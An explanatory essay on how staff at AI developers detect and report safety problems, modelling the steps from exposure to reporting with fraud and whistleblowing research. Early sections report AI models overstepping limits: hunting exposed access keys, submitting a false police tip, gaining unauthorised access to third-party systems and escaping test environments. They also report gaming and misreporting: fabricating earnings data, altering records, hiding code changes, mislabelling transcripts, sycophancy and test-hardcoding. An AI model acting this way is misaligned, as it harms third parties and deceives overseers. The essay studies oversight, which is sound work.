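# Which employees at AI developers can detect and report safety concerns

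## The steps between noticing a problem and someone acting on it

A few companies, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build the most capable AI systems. Their employees watch each system as it learns, test it before release and use it in their own work, so they are often the only people who can see it misbehave, or see a manager decide not to act on the problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, notes that developers deliberately release most of what outsiders learn about their practices. Employees disclose information only in exceptional circumstances.

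Whistleblowing is the usual word for what those employees do. Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational Dissidence*, gave the definition that most researchers still use, in which present or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. Their opening example is an employee who tells the press that top management refuses to correct flaws in a nuclear power plant. The whistleblower, on this account, lacks the authority to stop the practice, so the term covers a tester who writes to the board about a launch but not a chief executive who halts it. For AI, the definition should be slightly wider and include danger as well as wrongdoing, because a system can be dangerous before anyone has broken a rule.

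An internal report stays inside the organisation, as when a tester tells her manager, the company hotline or the board that her team skipped a safety test. An external report goes to someone outside, such as a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. Scholars have disagreed over whether an internal complaint counts as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli include it, partly because a report to anyone shows that somebody knows of the wrongdoing and means to stop it. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive defines "external reporting" more narrowly, as reporting to the competent authorities, and treats publication as a separate act (chapter *Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection*).

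Retaliation is harm that a worker suffers for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion, exclusion, loss of pay or threats. The Directive's definition includes omissions, so withholding a promotion could qualify. Near and Miceli describe an auditor at the US Defense Department who said his employer had transferred him against his will after he reported a contractor's overcharging for aircraft parts. Reporting was his job, which makes him a role-prescribed reporter. Safety evaluators at AI developers are in much the same position. Warnings they give in the ordinary course of their work are duty speech, which some laws do not treat as protected whistleblowing.

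An alignment failure happens when a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developer did not intend. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) describe a model that could not retrieve the information it needed for a task. It searched the code-sharing site GitHub for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts and finally made up earnings data. The broad definition of misalignment in Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) also includes much milder failures, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and test-hardcoding (writing code that passes a test without solving the problem). Other failures resemble misconduct by a human employee. Researchers at Anthropic list agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

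### The model's failure and the company's handling of it

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, filled in a tip form on the Philadelphia police department's website for unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. A spam filter had already caught the tip, which never reached a homicide investigator, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

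An employee could have reported what the model did or, separately, how the company dealt with it. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts or enter personal data but did not forbid it to submit forms, so the failure lay partly in the instructions. As for the company's response, 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police passed before Anthropic found the incident, and nine passed after. Anthropic published the case on 9 October, nine working days after finding it. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI's procedure allows six working days for a case that is ready to disclose, twelve if staff must first make a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases involving third parties. By that standard the disclosure was not especially slow, and the weak point was detection. Anthropic also disclosed the case voluntarily, in *Investigating unintended model actions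 in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which rates the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

The difference matters because a model's failure is not, by itself, anyone's misconduct. Developers run tests to find such failures, and a tester who reports one is doing their job. Whistleblowing in Near and Miceli's sense begins when the company suppresses the report, misdescribes it or releases the model regardless. The failure and the company's response may also be seen by different people, since the tester who read the transcript may never learn what was decided at the launch meeting, and someone at that meeting may never have seen the transcript.

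OpenAI has separate routes for reporting a model's behaviour and the company's own conduct. Under the procedure it announced in September 2026, any employee may flag suspected misbehaviour by a model to the safety and alignment teams, and an employee whom colleagues overrule on disclosure can go to senior leadership. Complaints about the company's conduct fall under a "Raising Concerns Policy". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a rule that lets any employee raise possible violations of OpenAI's safety framework or problems with how the company carries it out. Many legal protections for whistleblowers, however, cover only breaches of law, and as Bommasani and colleagues observe, a company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

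### Who works at a large AI developer

Team names differ between companies and responsibilities overlap, but the work is divided roughly as follows. A pre-training group builds the base model by training it to predict large amounts of text. A reinforcement learning group then gives the model tasks and rewards good results. Evaluation staff measure what the model can do and how it behaves, while red-teamers attack it to find its weak points. OpenAI runs evaluations throughout training and deployment, according to its *How we think about safety and alignment*. Safeguards and monitoring staff build the filters and alarms around the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an alarm that blocks a model's attempt to escape a testing environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Security and infrastructure engineers run the computing clusters, the sandboxes (sealed-off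 environments in which models work) and the permissions that control who can open which files. Product teams turn the model into something customers can use, and hear from those customers. Policy and legal staff deal with governments and advise on what the company must disclose. Leadership decides what to train and what to release. Contractors write training examples, grade answers, build tests and probe models before launch.

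The outside workforce can be large. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had months of access to unfinished versions, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Problems can also start in outsiders' work. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third parties' systems in four incidents, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to tests that a single outside partner had built. Outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR and the UK AI Security Institute, work at a greater distance from developers, as independent bodies that test models or investigate incidents.

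Most of these people also use the developer's models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, as a stage between research and public release, with its own safeguards. A lawyer or product manager who never reads a test result may still see a model behave oddly while using it.

### Four steps to an effective report

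Before anything can come of what an employee sees, four things have to happen, and each has a probability:

- e, exposure: the evidence comes before the person.
- r, recognition: having seen it, the person understands that it is a problem.
- s, speaking: having understood, the person decides to report it.
- c, connection: the report reaches someone able to act.

One person's chance of producing an effective report is e × r × s × c. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the multiplication is exact even where one step influences another.

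Exposure is hard because models produce far more text than people can read. When Anthropic searched for security incidents like the four above, its widest search covered about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude itself then reviewed. After such a search, what people see depends on what the software passes on.

Recognition and speaking correspond to the two decisions that Near and Miceli assign to the observer. People are more likely to judge something wrong when the evidence is unambiguous and the conduct conflicts with their own values or the organisation's stated ones. A model that invents earnings data is easy to recognise as a problem, unlike one that flatters its users slightly more than last month's version. People are more likely to report a problem when it seems serious, when they know where to take it, when they think reporting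 will work and when they could find another job if reporting went badly.

A warning has to reach the people with power over the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A warning about safeguards that stops with a team lead reaches none of these people. The board may also be poorly informed. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that information gaps between a board and senior management can be "extremely consequential", and proposes an internal audit team that would give the board independent information and serve as a trusted contact for whistleblowers.

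Near and Miceli's sequence starts later than this one, with a person who already believes they have evidence, so it has no exposure step. It also ends later, when the organisation decides whether to stop the practice and whether to punish the whistleblower. The four-step product only covers the steps until the report reaches someone with the power to act. That person may still do nothing, so the product is an upper limit on the chance that a report leads to a remedy.

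The steps also depend on one another. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees, which drew replies from about 65% of a random sample of 12,000. About 80% of respondents named the belief that reporting would be effective as one of their two most important motives, while about 40% named protection from retaliation. If AI company staff resemble them, a reporting channel that produces no action lowers c directly and then lowers s as people learn that reporting achieves nothing.

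For a group, the calculation runs through silence. One person fails to produce an effective report with probability 1 − ersc. If n people act independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − ersc)^n, so the chance of at least one effective report is

1 − (1 − ersc)^n

The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves. They compare eight evaluators who work with the evidence to 200 other staff who rarely see it.

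| Group | n | e | r | s | c | One person's chance | Chance of at least one effective report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10.8% | about 60% |
| Other staff | 200 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.054% | about 10% |

A single evaluator contributes slightly more than the other 200 employees combined. Willingness to speak (s) is 0.3 in both rows, so the difference comes from access, the expertise to read the evidence, and knowing whom to tell. Doubling the other staff to 400 raises their figure only to 19%, while giving the original 200 ten times the exposure (0.2 instead of 0.02) raises it to 66%. Evaluators already see nearly everything, so more exposure would help them little, but doubling s to 0.6 raises their figure from 60% to 86%.

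### When colleagues stay silent together

In a real team, one person's silence tells you a good deal about whether the next person will stay silent, but the formula treats the two as independent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers why AI company staff might hold back from outside reviewers. A release or a jump in the company's value can reward everyone at once, and employees may worry about the company's legal exposure or about breaching their confidentiality agreements. These pressures affect all eight evaluators at the same time.

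In an extreme case, again with invented numbers, the mood in the team is such that all eight would speak in 30% of situations and none would in the other 70%. The average willingness is still 0.3, but the chance of at least one effective report drops from 60% to 29%. Hiring more evaluators barely helps, because the chance can never exceed 30%. In a milder case, where s is 0.5 half the time and 0.1 the other half, the chance is about 52%. For a given average willingness, any variation shared by the whole group makes an effective report less likely (a consequence of Jensen's inequality, since the chance of no effective report, (1 − ersc)^n, is a convex function of s).

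Evaluators may also stay silent when none of them is afraid. Each knows that seven colleagues have read the same transcript and may assume that one of them will raise it, as bystanders at an accident often do. s then falls as the group grows. If it falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the eight evaluators have a 25% chance of producing an effective report, lower than the 29% chance for three evaluators who each act as though alone.

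The other steps can also fail for everyone at once. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that should have been included, so everyone who relied on that search missed the fourth incident. Staff found the missing set only when they were assembling transcripts to share with METR. Connection can fail in the same way if every report goes to the same manager. Suppose that manager is equally likely to pass on all of the evaluators' warnings or none of them. The chance of an effective report is then 43%, and it could not exceed 50% however courageous the evaluators were. If every warning also goes to a second recipient, who is equally unreliable but independent of the first, the chance rises to 64%.

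## How a person's job shapes what they see and whether they report it

The eight evaluators in the invented example outdid 200 colleagues mostly because they saw more. Real evidence on the same question comes from corporate fraud, which, like a model's misbehaviour, usually leaves traces in internal company records that only some staff handle.

### Who brought corporate fraud to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how each reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 became public. The detailed counts below come from the manuscript version (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009). They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept the 501 against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million and some special categories,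 such as disputes over mutual fund trading. They also removed 14 companies that seemed to have settled only to avoid bad publicity, which left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, because companies that settle almost never admit wrongdoing.

For each case, the three economists read about 800 news articles to find who started the events that led to its exposure. Often it was not the person the newspapers called the whistleblower. They credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press made famous.

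Management or the board revealed 64 of the 216 frauds. Dyck and colleagues excluded these cases because nobody can count the frauds that boards and internal controls stop before the public hears of them. The other 152 were revealed as follows.

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of 152 | Duty concerning financial fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | Usually none |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | None |
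| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | None |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | None |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | Mostly enforce other rules |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | Disclose it if they find it |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | Look for it |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | None |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | None |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | None |

The figure for short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, is the least certain in the table. Only five of their 22 cases were clear from news coverage. The economists inferred the other 17 from unusually heavy bets against the company in the months before the story broke.

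Auditors and the SEC together revealed 26 frauds, as many as employees did. Adding industry regulators brings the total to 46, or 30%, but that defines a mandate loosely. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the study, notes that auditors had to disclose fraud they found but had no duty to search for it. Industry regulators were not responsible for financial fraud.

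The table counts cases, not cases per person, and a company has far more employees than auditors, so it doesn't show that people with a mandate are poor detectors. The same problem affects the latest fraud survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), which covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that 55% of the tips came from employees, and that tips uncover almost three times as many frauds as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees' tips therefore account for about 24% of detections and internal audit for about 15%.

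Suppose, for illustration, that a typical company in that survey has 10,000 employees, including 20 internal auditors. Each auditor would then detect roughly 300 times as much fraud as each of the other employees. As with the hypothetical evaluators, a person whose job is to look for problems finds far more of them than another employee does, but here the other employees still find more in total because there are so many of them.

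### Information that comes with the work

Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, Dyck and colleagues argue that employees, analysts and industry regulators find so much fraud, despite having no duty to look for it, because they pick up relevant information in their ordinary work. An engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities ran into misconduct by management while trying to maintain safety standards. A regulator uncovered securities fraud at Schein Pharmaceutical while using its powers to demand documents for a purpose unrelated to finance. Someone looking for fraud from outside, by contrast, has to search a great deal of material that contains none.

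To test the idea statistically, they treated all ten types in the table as candidates in each of the 152 cases and checked which characteristics predicted who revealed the fraud. Candidates without inside access were 15 percentage points less likely to be the revealer. A possible financial reward raised the probability by 23 points, and a possible career gain raised it by 11.5.

The result for access is weaker than it looks. The economists coded only two of the ten types, employees and auditors, as having inside access, so the estimate also captures anything else those two have in common. They based the coding on where the people who revealed frauds had got their information, which is little guide to what people who stayed silent knew. And when they weighted the cases by the size of fines and settlements, the effect of access became statistically indistinguishable from zero. They think the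 difficulty of finding information stops mattering when the stakes are high enough. Secret tips to reporters could also explain the change. The media's share rises from 13% to 24% under the same weighting, and the dataset credits a newspaper whenever its story names no source for the information, so an employee's secret tip would be counted as a journalist's discovery. The economists acknowledge that this kind of error would understate the role of employees, and it is probably most common in the biggest stories, which attract the most reporters.

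Fraud is a misleading guide to AI in one respect, because public companies have to publish accounts, while no comparable body of published records exists for a model that a developer has trained but not released. Analysts and short sellers, who work largely from financial reports and industry trends, revealed 43 of the 152 frauds. The public can find faults in a released AI product by using it, but before release the analysts and short sellers have no counterpart, so more of the burden falls on staff and on any outside evaluators the company lets in.

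### Telling access apart from willingness

A group may report often because its members see a lot (e, in the notation of the first section) or because they are ready to speak (s). The healthcare cases in Dyck and colleagues nearly separate these two explanations. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30% of the money recovered, and healthcare companies bill the government heavily. Employees revealed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%).

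Healthcare employees probably reveal more frauds because they are more willing to report them, rather than because they see more. They might see more if their companies have fewer layers of management, since more of the staff would then work close enough to the executives to notice what they do. The economists therefore added a measure of how many layers each industry has. Employees in industries with more layers did reveal fewer frauds, which fits the idea that people far from decisions see less, but the healthcare effect remained as large as before. It also remained after they controlled for regulated industries, whose staff might be more sensitive to wrongdoing. However, the healthcare figure rests on seven cases, and three fewer would have brought it down to 24%.

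A person's job can also determine whether exposing wrongdoing helps or hurts them. For a journalist, exposing a fraud is a professional success. Of the 17 reporters whose careers the economists followed, 18% had moved to a better job within a year and none to a worse one. Of 154 colleagues in similar posts, 10% had moved to a better job and 12% to a worse one. Three quarters of the stories carried the reporter's name, while ten of the 26 entries in the economists' list of employee whistleblowers give no name.

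At least eight of the 26 entries on that list involve accounting or finance staff, among them a corporate controller, an assistant treasurer and the chief financial officer of a division. Two involve engineers. Unionised maintenance workers were the source at the airline America West, and doctors at the medical company PhyCor. Finance staff make up a small part of most workforces, so they are heavily over-represented, but the access to false accounts that their work gives them is enough to explain this. The list does not show that accountants are braver than engineers, and a list of safety scandals would presumably contain more engineers.

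### What thirty famous cases cannot show

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked beyond fraud. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers, and the other on Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most commonly intelligence (20%) and energy (17%). They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and press reports.

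At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders. About 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90% had what the dataset calls complete knowledge of the wrongdoing, meaning they knew its general scope and nature, if not every detail. Between 20% and 33% were complicit in it. Half first reported internally and half externally, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. At least two thirds first reported within a year of discovering the problem.

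These figures cannot show what sort of person speaks up, because everyone in the sample spoke up and succeeded. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and would have liked to include reports that achieved nothing and wrongdoing that nobody reported. They gathered some information on colleagues who kept quiet, but judged it too sparse and imprecise to release as data.

Of the reporters, 90% had complete knowledge. To learn whether knowing the whole story makes people more likely to report, you also need to know how many of the people who saw something knew the whole story. The relative chance of reporting is the odds of complete knowledge among reporters, 9 to 1, divided by the same odds among all observers. The dataset is compatible with three very different cases: If half of the observers knew everything, the fully informed were nine times as likely to report as people who knew only part of the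 story. If 90% did, complete knowledge made no difference. If 97% did, the fully informed were only a little over a quarter as likely to report.

The sample is also biased towards famous cases. Somebody who reported a fragment and could not persuade anyone is unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, so the sample would lean towards people with complete knowledge even if people with fragments reported just as often. The even split between internal and external first reports is probably skewed too. When a manager listens to an internal warning and fixes the problem, there is no scandal and no Wikipedia entry, so the true share of first reports made internally is likely to be well above half. Beri and Baker defend some of their other patterns by pointing to studies without this bias. One of those studies also found that whistleblowers move towards outside recipients as the process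 goes on, which supports the shift to external reporting but is little evidence of how many people report internally first.

Above all, the sample doesn't show what share of the people who saw the wrongdoing reported it. The fraud data have a milder form of this problem because they include only frauds that came to light. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had already begun. From the number exposed, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) later estimated in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. If that proportion held for the earlier sample, there would have been about 430 unknown cases in addition to the 216 known ones, and the 26 that employees revealed would be about 4% of the total. This is a rough calculation because the two studies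 don't define fraud identically, but it suggests that known cases alone can substantially overstate the share of frauds that employees reveal.

### Reporting rates by occupation

Incident systems and regulators' hotlines record minor matters as well as scandals, so they avoid the bias towards famous cases, but their counts still depend on how many problems each group sees. Suppose 600 nurses at a hospital file 900 incident reports in a year and 200 doctors file 100. Each nurse files an average of 1.5 reports and each doctor 0.5, so nurses seem three times as willing to report. But if a nurse witnesses six incidents a year and a doctor two, both report a quarter of what they see. If doctors also witness six, they report only about 8%. The same difficulty arises when a regulator counts safety allegations from a nuclear plant's employees and contractors. Contractors who do much of the maintenance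 during a shutdown will come across more faults than permanent office staff, and may report more of them without being more willing to report.

The remedy is to ask people what they saw as well as what they reported. Researchers in the Australian project "Whistling While They Work" did this across the public sector. *Who blows the whistle, who doesn't and why?* (Wortley, Cassematis and Donkin, 2008), a chapter from that project, measures the proportion of employees who spoke up among those who perceived wrongdoing. Whistleblowing was more common than people generally believed, but large numbers of employees had clearly observed wrongdoing and done nothing about it. The proportions differed significantly between organisations, which means that where people work affects their willingness to report wrongdoing as well as what they see.

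*Whistle-blowing in the Australian Public Service* (Fieger and Rice, 2018) identifies various occupational and professional groups as "at risk" of low reporting, along with employees from non-English-speaking backgrounds. People in small organisations were also less likely to report. The occupational differences suggest that people who understand the same problem may not respond to it in the same way. An AI developer employs machine learning researchers, security engineers, lawyers and policy staff, whose professions have different habits about when to raise an alarm and with whom. For example, a security engineer expects to file a report about a suspicious login, while a researcher who notices odd behaviour in a model may see it as an interesting result to look into later.

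The share of noticed problems that a person reports can be misleading, because it depends on how many problems they notice. Suppose an experienced evaluator notices twenty problems in a year and reports ten, while a product manager notices one and reports it. The evaluator's reporting rate is 50% and the product manager's is 100%, but the evaluator made ten times as many reports. Training people to notice smaller problems can also lower their reporting rate while making them more useful. Comparisons between occupations are therefore most informative when everyone has seen the same incident, or at least incidents of similar severity.

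### When reporting is part of the job

Employees with a duty to report don't have to ask whether a concern is their business, and they usually know whom to tell. Colleagues are less likely to see their reports as disloyal. Silence is also riskier for them, because someone may later ask why they said nothing when it was their job to notice.

The fraud data allow something close to a test of whether auditors' duties and incentives affect how often they reveal fraud. After the Enron scandal, a new auditing standard and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave auditors more responsibility and more reason to fear the consequences of missing a fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors revealed 7 of the 114 externally detected frauds that ended before the Act (6%) and 9 of the 38 that ended after it (24%). All of the auditors' cases from before the Act required the company to correct its published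 accounts, while the later cases included other kinds.

A stronger duty may well have caused that rise, but the Act also made other major changes. It barred audit firms from selling consulting work to the companies they audited, and it had independent directors, instead of management, choose the auditor. The collapse of Arthur Andersen had also just shown every other firm that a failure could destroy it. The economists say their data cannot separate these explanations, and nine cases would be weak evidence for doing so. If the duty caused the rise, then an AI developer that writes "report safety problems" into an evaluator's job description should see some benefit. If the rise came from changing who hires and fires the auditor, the same words will have little effect on an evaluator whose bonus and promotion depend on the head of the product being evaluated.

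Auditors needed some independence. Of the 16 auditing firms that revealed a fraud, half lost the client within the year or shortly afterwards. The rate was about 15% when someone else outside the company exposed the fraud, and normal turnover at large companies was 5%. The company ended the relationship in nine out of ten of these changes. The auditors' duty to report did not stop clients from replacing them, and revealing fraud did not win them significantly more new clients.

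Narrow assignments also leave more problems that are no one's job to catch, and an employee who notices one may not report it. In 2005, the head of one of the four largest accounting firms explained that investors mistake an audit for an assurance that a company is healthy, when auditors only attest that its financial statements are accurate, using information the company provides. An evaluator at an AI developer could reason the same way. If her assignment is to measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and she notices that it misreported its own work, she may finish the measurement and leave the misreporting to whoever handles honesty.

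Reports required by someone's job are frequent, which creates a different problem at the connection step (c). A manager who receives a list of concerns before every launch learns that most launches go well anyway and may become indifferent to the lists. This indifference can be rational, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5% of launches have a serious flaw. An evaluator, whose job is to raise concerns, objects to 90% of the flawed launches and 40% of the sound ones, so when she objects, the chance that the launch is seriously flawed is only about 11%. An engineer on another team, with no duty to comment, objects to 20% of the flawed launches and 1% of the sound ones, so when he objects, the chance is about 51%.

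The evaluator catches four and a half times as many of the flawed launches, but a warning from the engineer is stronger evidence of a flaw. A manager who reacts only to surprising warnings will therefore overlook the better detector. The evaluator's objections can carry much more weight if she grades them by seriousness. If she marks 70% of the flawed launches and only 2% of the sound ones as grounds for delay, a launch with that mark has a 65% chance of a serious flaw, which is higher than for a launch the engineer objects to. The mark stays informative only if she uses it sparingly, and pressuring her not to use it at all is as damaging as letting her use it every time.

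This discounting is an argument from probability, and none of the fraud studies measured it, but it is a reason to count the two kinds of report separately. An organisation with a large audit and complaints department will have a high overall reporting rate even if nobody outside that department reports anything. Similarly, if an AI developer's safety teams log thousands of issues each year, that total is a measure of how hard the evaluators work and almost no evidence of whether an infrastructure engineer would speak up. The law also sometimes distinguishes between the two groups, as the later section on legal protection explains.

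### When everyone already knows

For *The voice bystander effect* (2019), Hussain, Shu and colleagues ran one survey and two experiments to test whether employees leave a shared problem for one another to report, as the first section supposed they might. *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), a summary from Maryland Smith, the business school where two of the researchers worked, gives the details.

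The survey covered 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company. Employees were less willing to raise a problem with management when they believed that their colleagues also knew about it. A survey cannot show whether this belief causes the silence, since people may keep quiet about a problem for some other reason and it then becomes an open secret. The two experiments address that objection because the researchers could vary the conditions. One placed 163 undergraduates in a laboratory hierarchy, and the other gave 440 working adults in the United States a workplace scenario. The pattern held in all three studies, even after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking and whether they thought it would make a difference, so neither fear nor a sense of futility accounts for the silence. People felt less personally responsible for reporting a problem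 when they believed that others knew about it too.

Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where an employee's peers have good relationships with managers, because one of those peers could plausibly pass the message on. They report evidence for this. The effect could therefore discourage reporting even on a well-run safety team. If all eight evaluators talk easily to the head of research, each can reasonably assume that another has already raised the concern.

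What the studies measured, however, was one person's willingness, and a group can still be more likely to speak when its members are individually less so. Suppose a lone witness has a 50% chance of reporting, and that with n witnesses each one's chance falls to 50% divided by n. The chance that at least one reports is then

1 − (1 − 0.5/n)^n

which is 44% for two witnesses and 40% for eight, and never drops below 39%. So willingness has to fall at least about as fast as the group grows before extra witnesses do any harm, and even then the harm is modest. If it falls more slowly, additional witnesses help. With eight witnesses who each have a 10% chance, the group reaches 57%, better than the lone witness.

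The bystander effect could be stronger or weaker for real wrongdoing than in these studies. The undergraduates and scenario readers had no careers at risk, and the problems people raise with a manager at an electronics company are mostly ordinary. When people could lose their jobs for reporting, they have more to gain from letting a colleague go first, so the effect might be stronger. But someone who knows that seven others have read the same transcript can expect corroboration. Eight people are harder to dismiss as confused or disgruntled than one, and it is harder to work out which of them wrote to the board. This may partly explain why Fieger and Rice found less reporting in small organisations, where a bystander effect alone would lead to more.

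Assigning the duty to report to a particular person removes the ambiguity about who should act, which the bystander effect depends on. If a team's rota makes one employee responsible for logging anything suspicious in Tuesday's transcripts, she cannot assume that a colleague has done it. But her colleagues may conclude that the matter is now hers alone. If she misses a problem or decides that it falls outside her assignment, colleagues who also saw it have a better excuse for staying silent than they had before.

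## How seniority affects reporting

Seniority affects reporting through both the rank of the person who sees wrongdoing and the gap in rank between that person and whoever is responsible. For example, a research director who sees a junior engineer deleting an inconvenient test result can tell the engineer to stop, but an engineer who sees the director order the deletion would have to accuse someone who influences her pay. Researchers have mostly studied rank and the gap in rank separately, and their findings on the gap are much more consistent than their findings on rank.

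### Whether senior employees report more

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. Their results are the usual basis for the view that whistleblowers tend to hold higher positions and to have served longer than people who observe wrongdoing but stay silent. They suggest that older, longer-serving, higher-level staff have the commitment and power to speak up where others would leave (quoted in Hai-Jew, *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*).

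*Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* (Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, 2009) also counts position among the more consistent predictors of reporting, but it lists five studies that found no link. Two of the positive results it cites come from one series of surveys of US federal employees in the early 1980s, so they are not fully independent. The studies it reviews conflict on length of service. Several suggest that it affects where people report more than whether they do, and that newcomers are more inclined to report outside the organisation. Newcomers may not know the internal channels, and they have less invested in the organisation. However, one of these studies used 63 wrongful-dismissal lawsuits, and people who sue their employer are unlikely to be typical of newcomers.

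Many of these studies ask people what they would do. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more closely related to stated intentions than to actual reporting. A trait linked to saying one would report may therefore predict little about what people do at work.

In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia to compare intentions to report wrongdoing with actual reporting. Nearly a fifth had suspected a serious economic crime at their current company and said whether they had reported it. The others said what they would do if they came across one. Neither rank nor length of service had a statistically significant effect in either group, and Oelrich concludes that status may not be decisive.

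The data are too limited to support that conclusion, because only 215 people in the analysis had faced a real decision about reporting. Among them, each step up in rank was associated with about 19% higher odds of reporting, but the 95% confidence interval implied by Oelrich's figures runs from 10% lower to 56% higher. A moderate effect of rank is therefore still possible, and detecting a small one would require a much larger sample.

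### The survey of federal employees

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) uses a 2010 survey of US federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that protects federal staff from unfair treatment. The Board invited 71,970 full-time employees and 42,020 replied. About one in ten respondents to the relevant question had seen illegal or wasteful activity, or obtained direct evidence of it, in the previous year.

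Of those witnesses, 1,764 told someone with authority, 1,312 told nobody, and 601 told only family, friends, co-workers or an unspecified "other". Dungan and colleagues left out this last group because telling a friend is not clearly whistleblowing. The reporting rate is 48% if the group is counted as silent and 57% if it is excluded. About 95% of the people who reported told someone inside their agency, even if they also went outside. By contrast, the thirty famous whistleblowers' first reports were split evenly between internal and external, which supports the suspicion that fame distorts that sample.

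The researchers grouped the survey questions into 14 factors and tested how well each predicted reporting while holding the other 13 constant. For a group in which 57% report, the results below show what share would report if the group scored one point higher on a factor (the survey's scales ran to four or five points).

| One point more of | Change in the odds of reporting | Share who would report |
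|---|---|---|
| Concern for people outside the organisation | up 32% | 64% |
| Understanding of what the watchdog agencies do | up 16% | 61% |
| Belief that the organisation treats staff fairly | up 13% | 60% |
| Worry about disloyalty or harm to colleagues and the organisation | down 12% | 54% |
| Doubt about the proof or the seriousness | down 17% | 53% |

Dungan and colleagues then added supervisory status, education and years of service, which together did not significantly improve the predictions. Considered individually, supervisory status had a small effect. Each step on a scale from non-supervisor to executive raised the odds of reporting by about 9%, which would move the same group from 57% to 59%. This effect was much smaller than that of caring about outsiders or knowing which agency does what. Years of service made no detectable difference.

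People answered these questions after deciding whether to report, so they may have described their values to fit that decision, emphasizing concern for others if they had spoken up or loyalty if they had not. To reduce this problem, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 American workers about their values first, without telling them that whistleblowing would come up. Only concern for others and worry about disloyalty significantly predicted the workers' decisions, which were hypothetical this time. The federal data are also mostly about waste, which made up 60% of the problems witnesses described. Risks to public health or safety made up only 4%.

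### How rank can change what looks wrong

Kennedy and Anderson found the opposite. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study finds that as leaders gain power, dissent against unethical behavior declines* (2017) reports that in their three studies, one of which analysed survey data from federal employees, people of higher rank were less likely to object to unethical practices. Their explanation is that high-ranking people identify more strongly with the organisation, so they see its practices as more ethical and don't form an objection in the first place.

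The two results may be compatible. Dungan and colleagues compared senior and junior staff who worried equally about loyalty. If rank discourages dissent by strengthening people's attachment to the organisation, that comparison leaves out part of the effect. They also analysed only people who said they had seen wrongdoing, so an executive who saw the same conduct but thought it acceptable would have been excluded.

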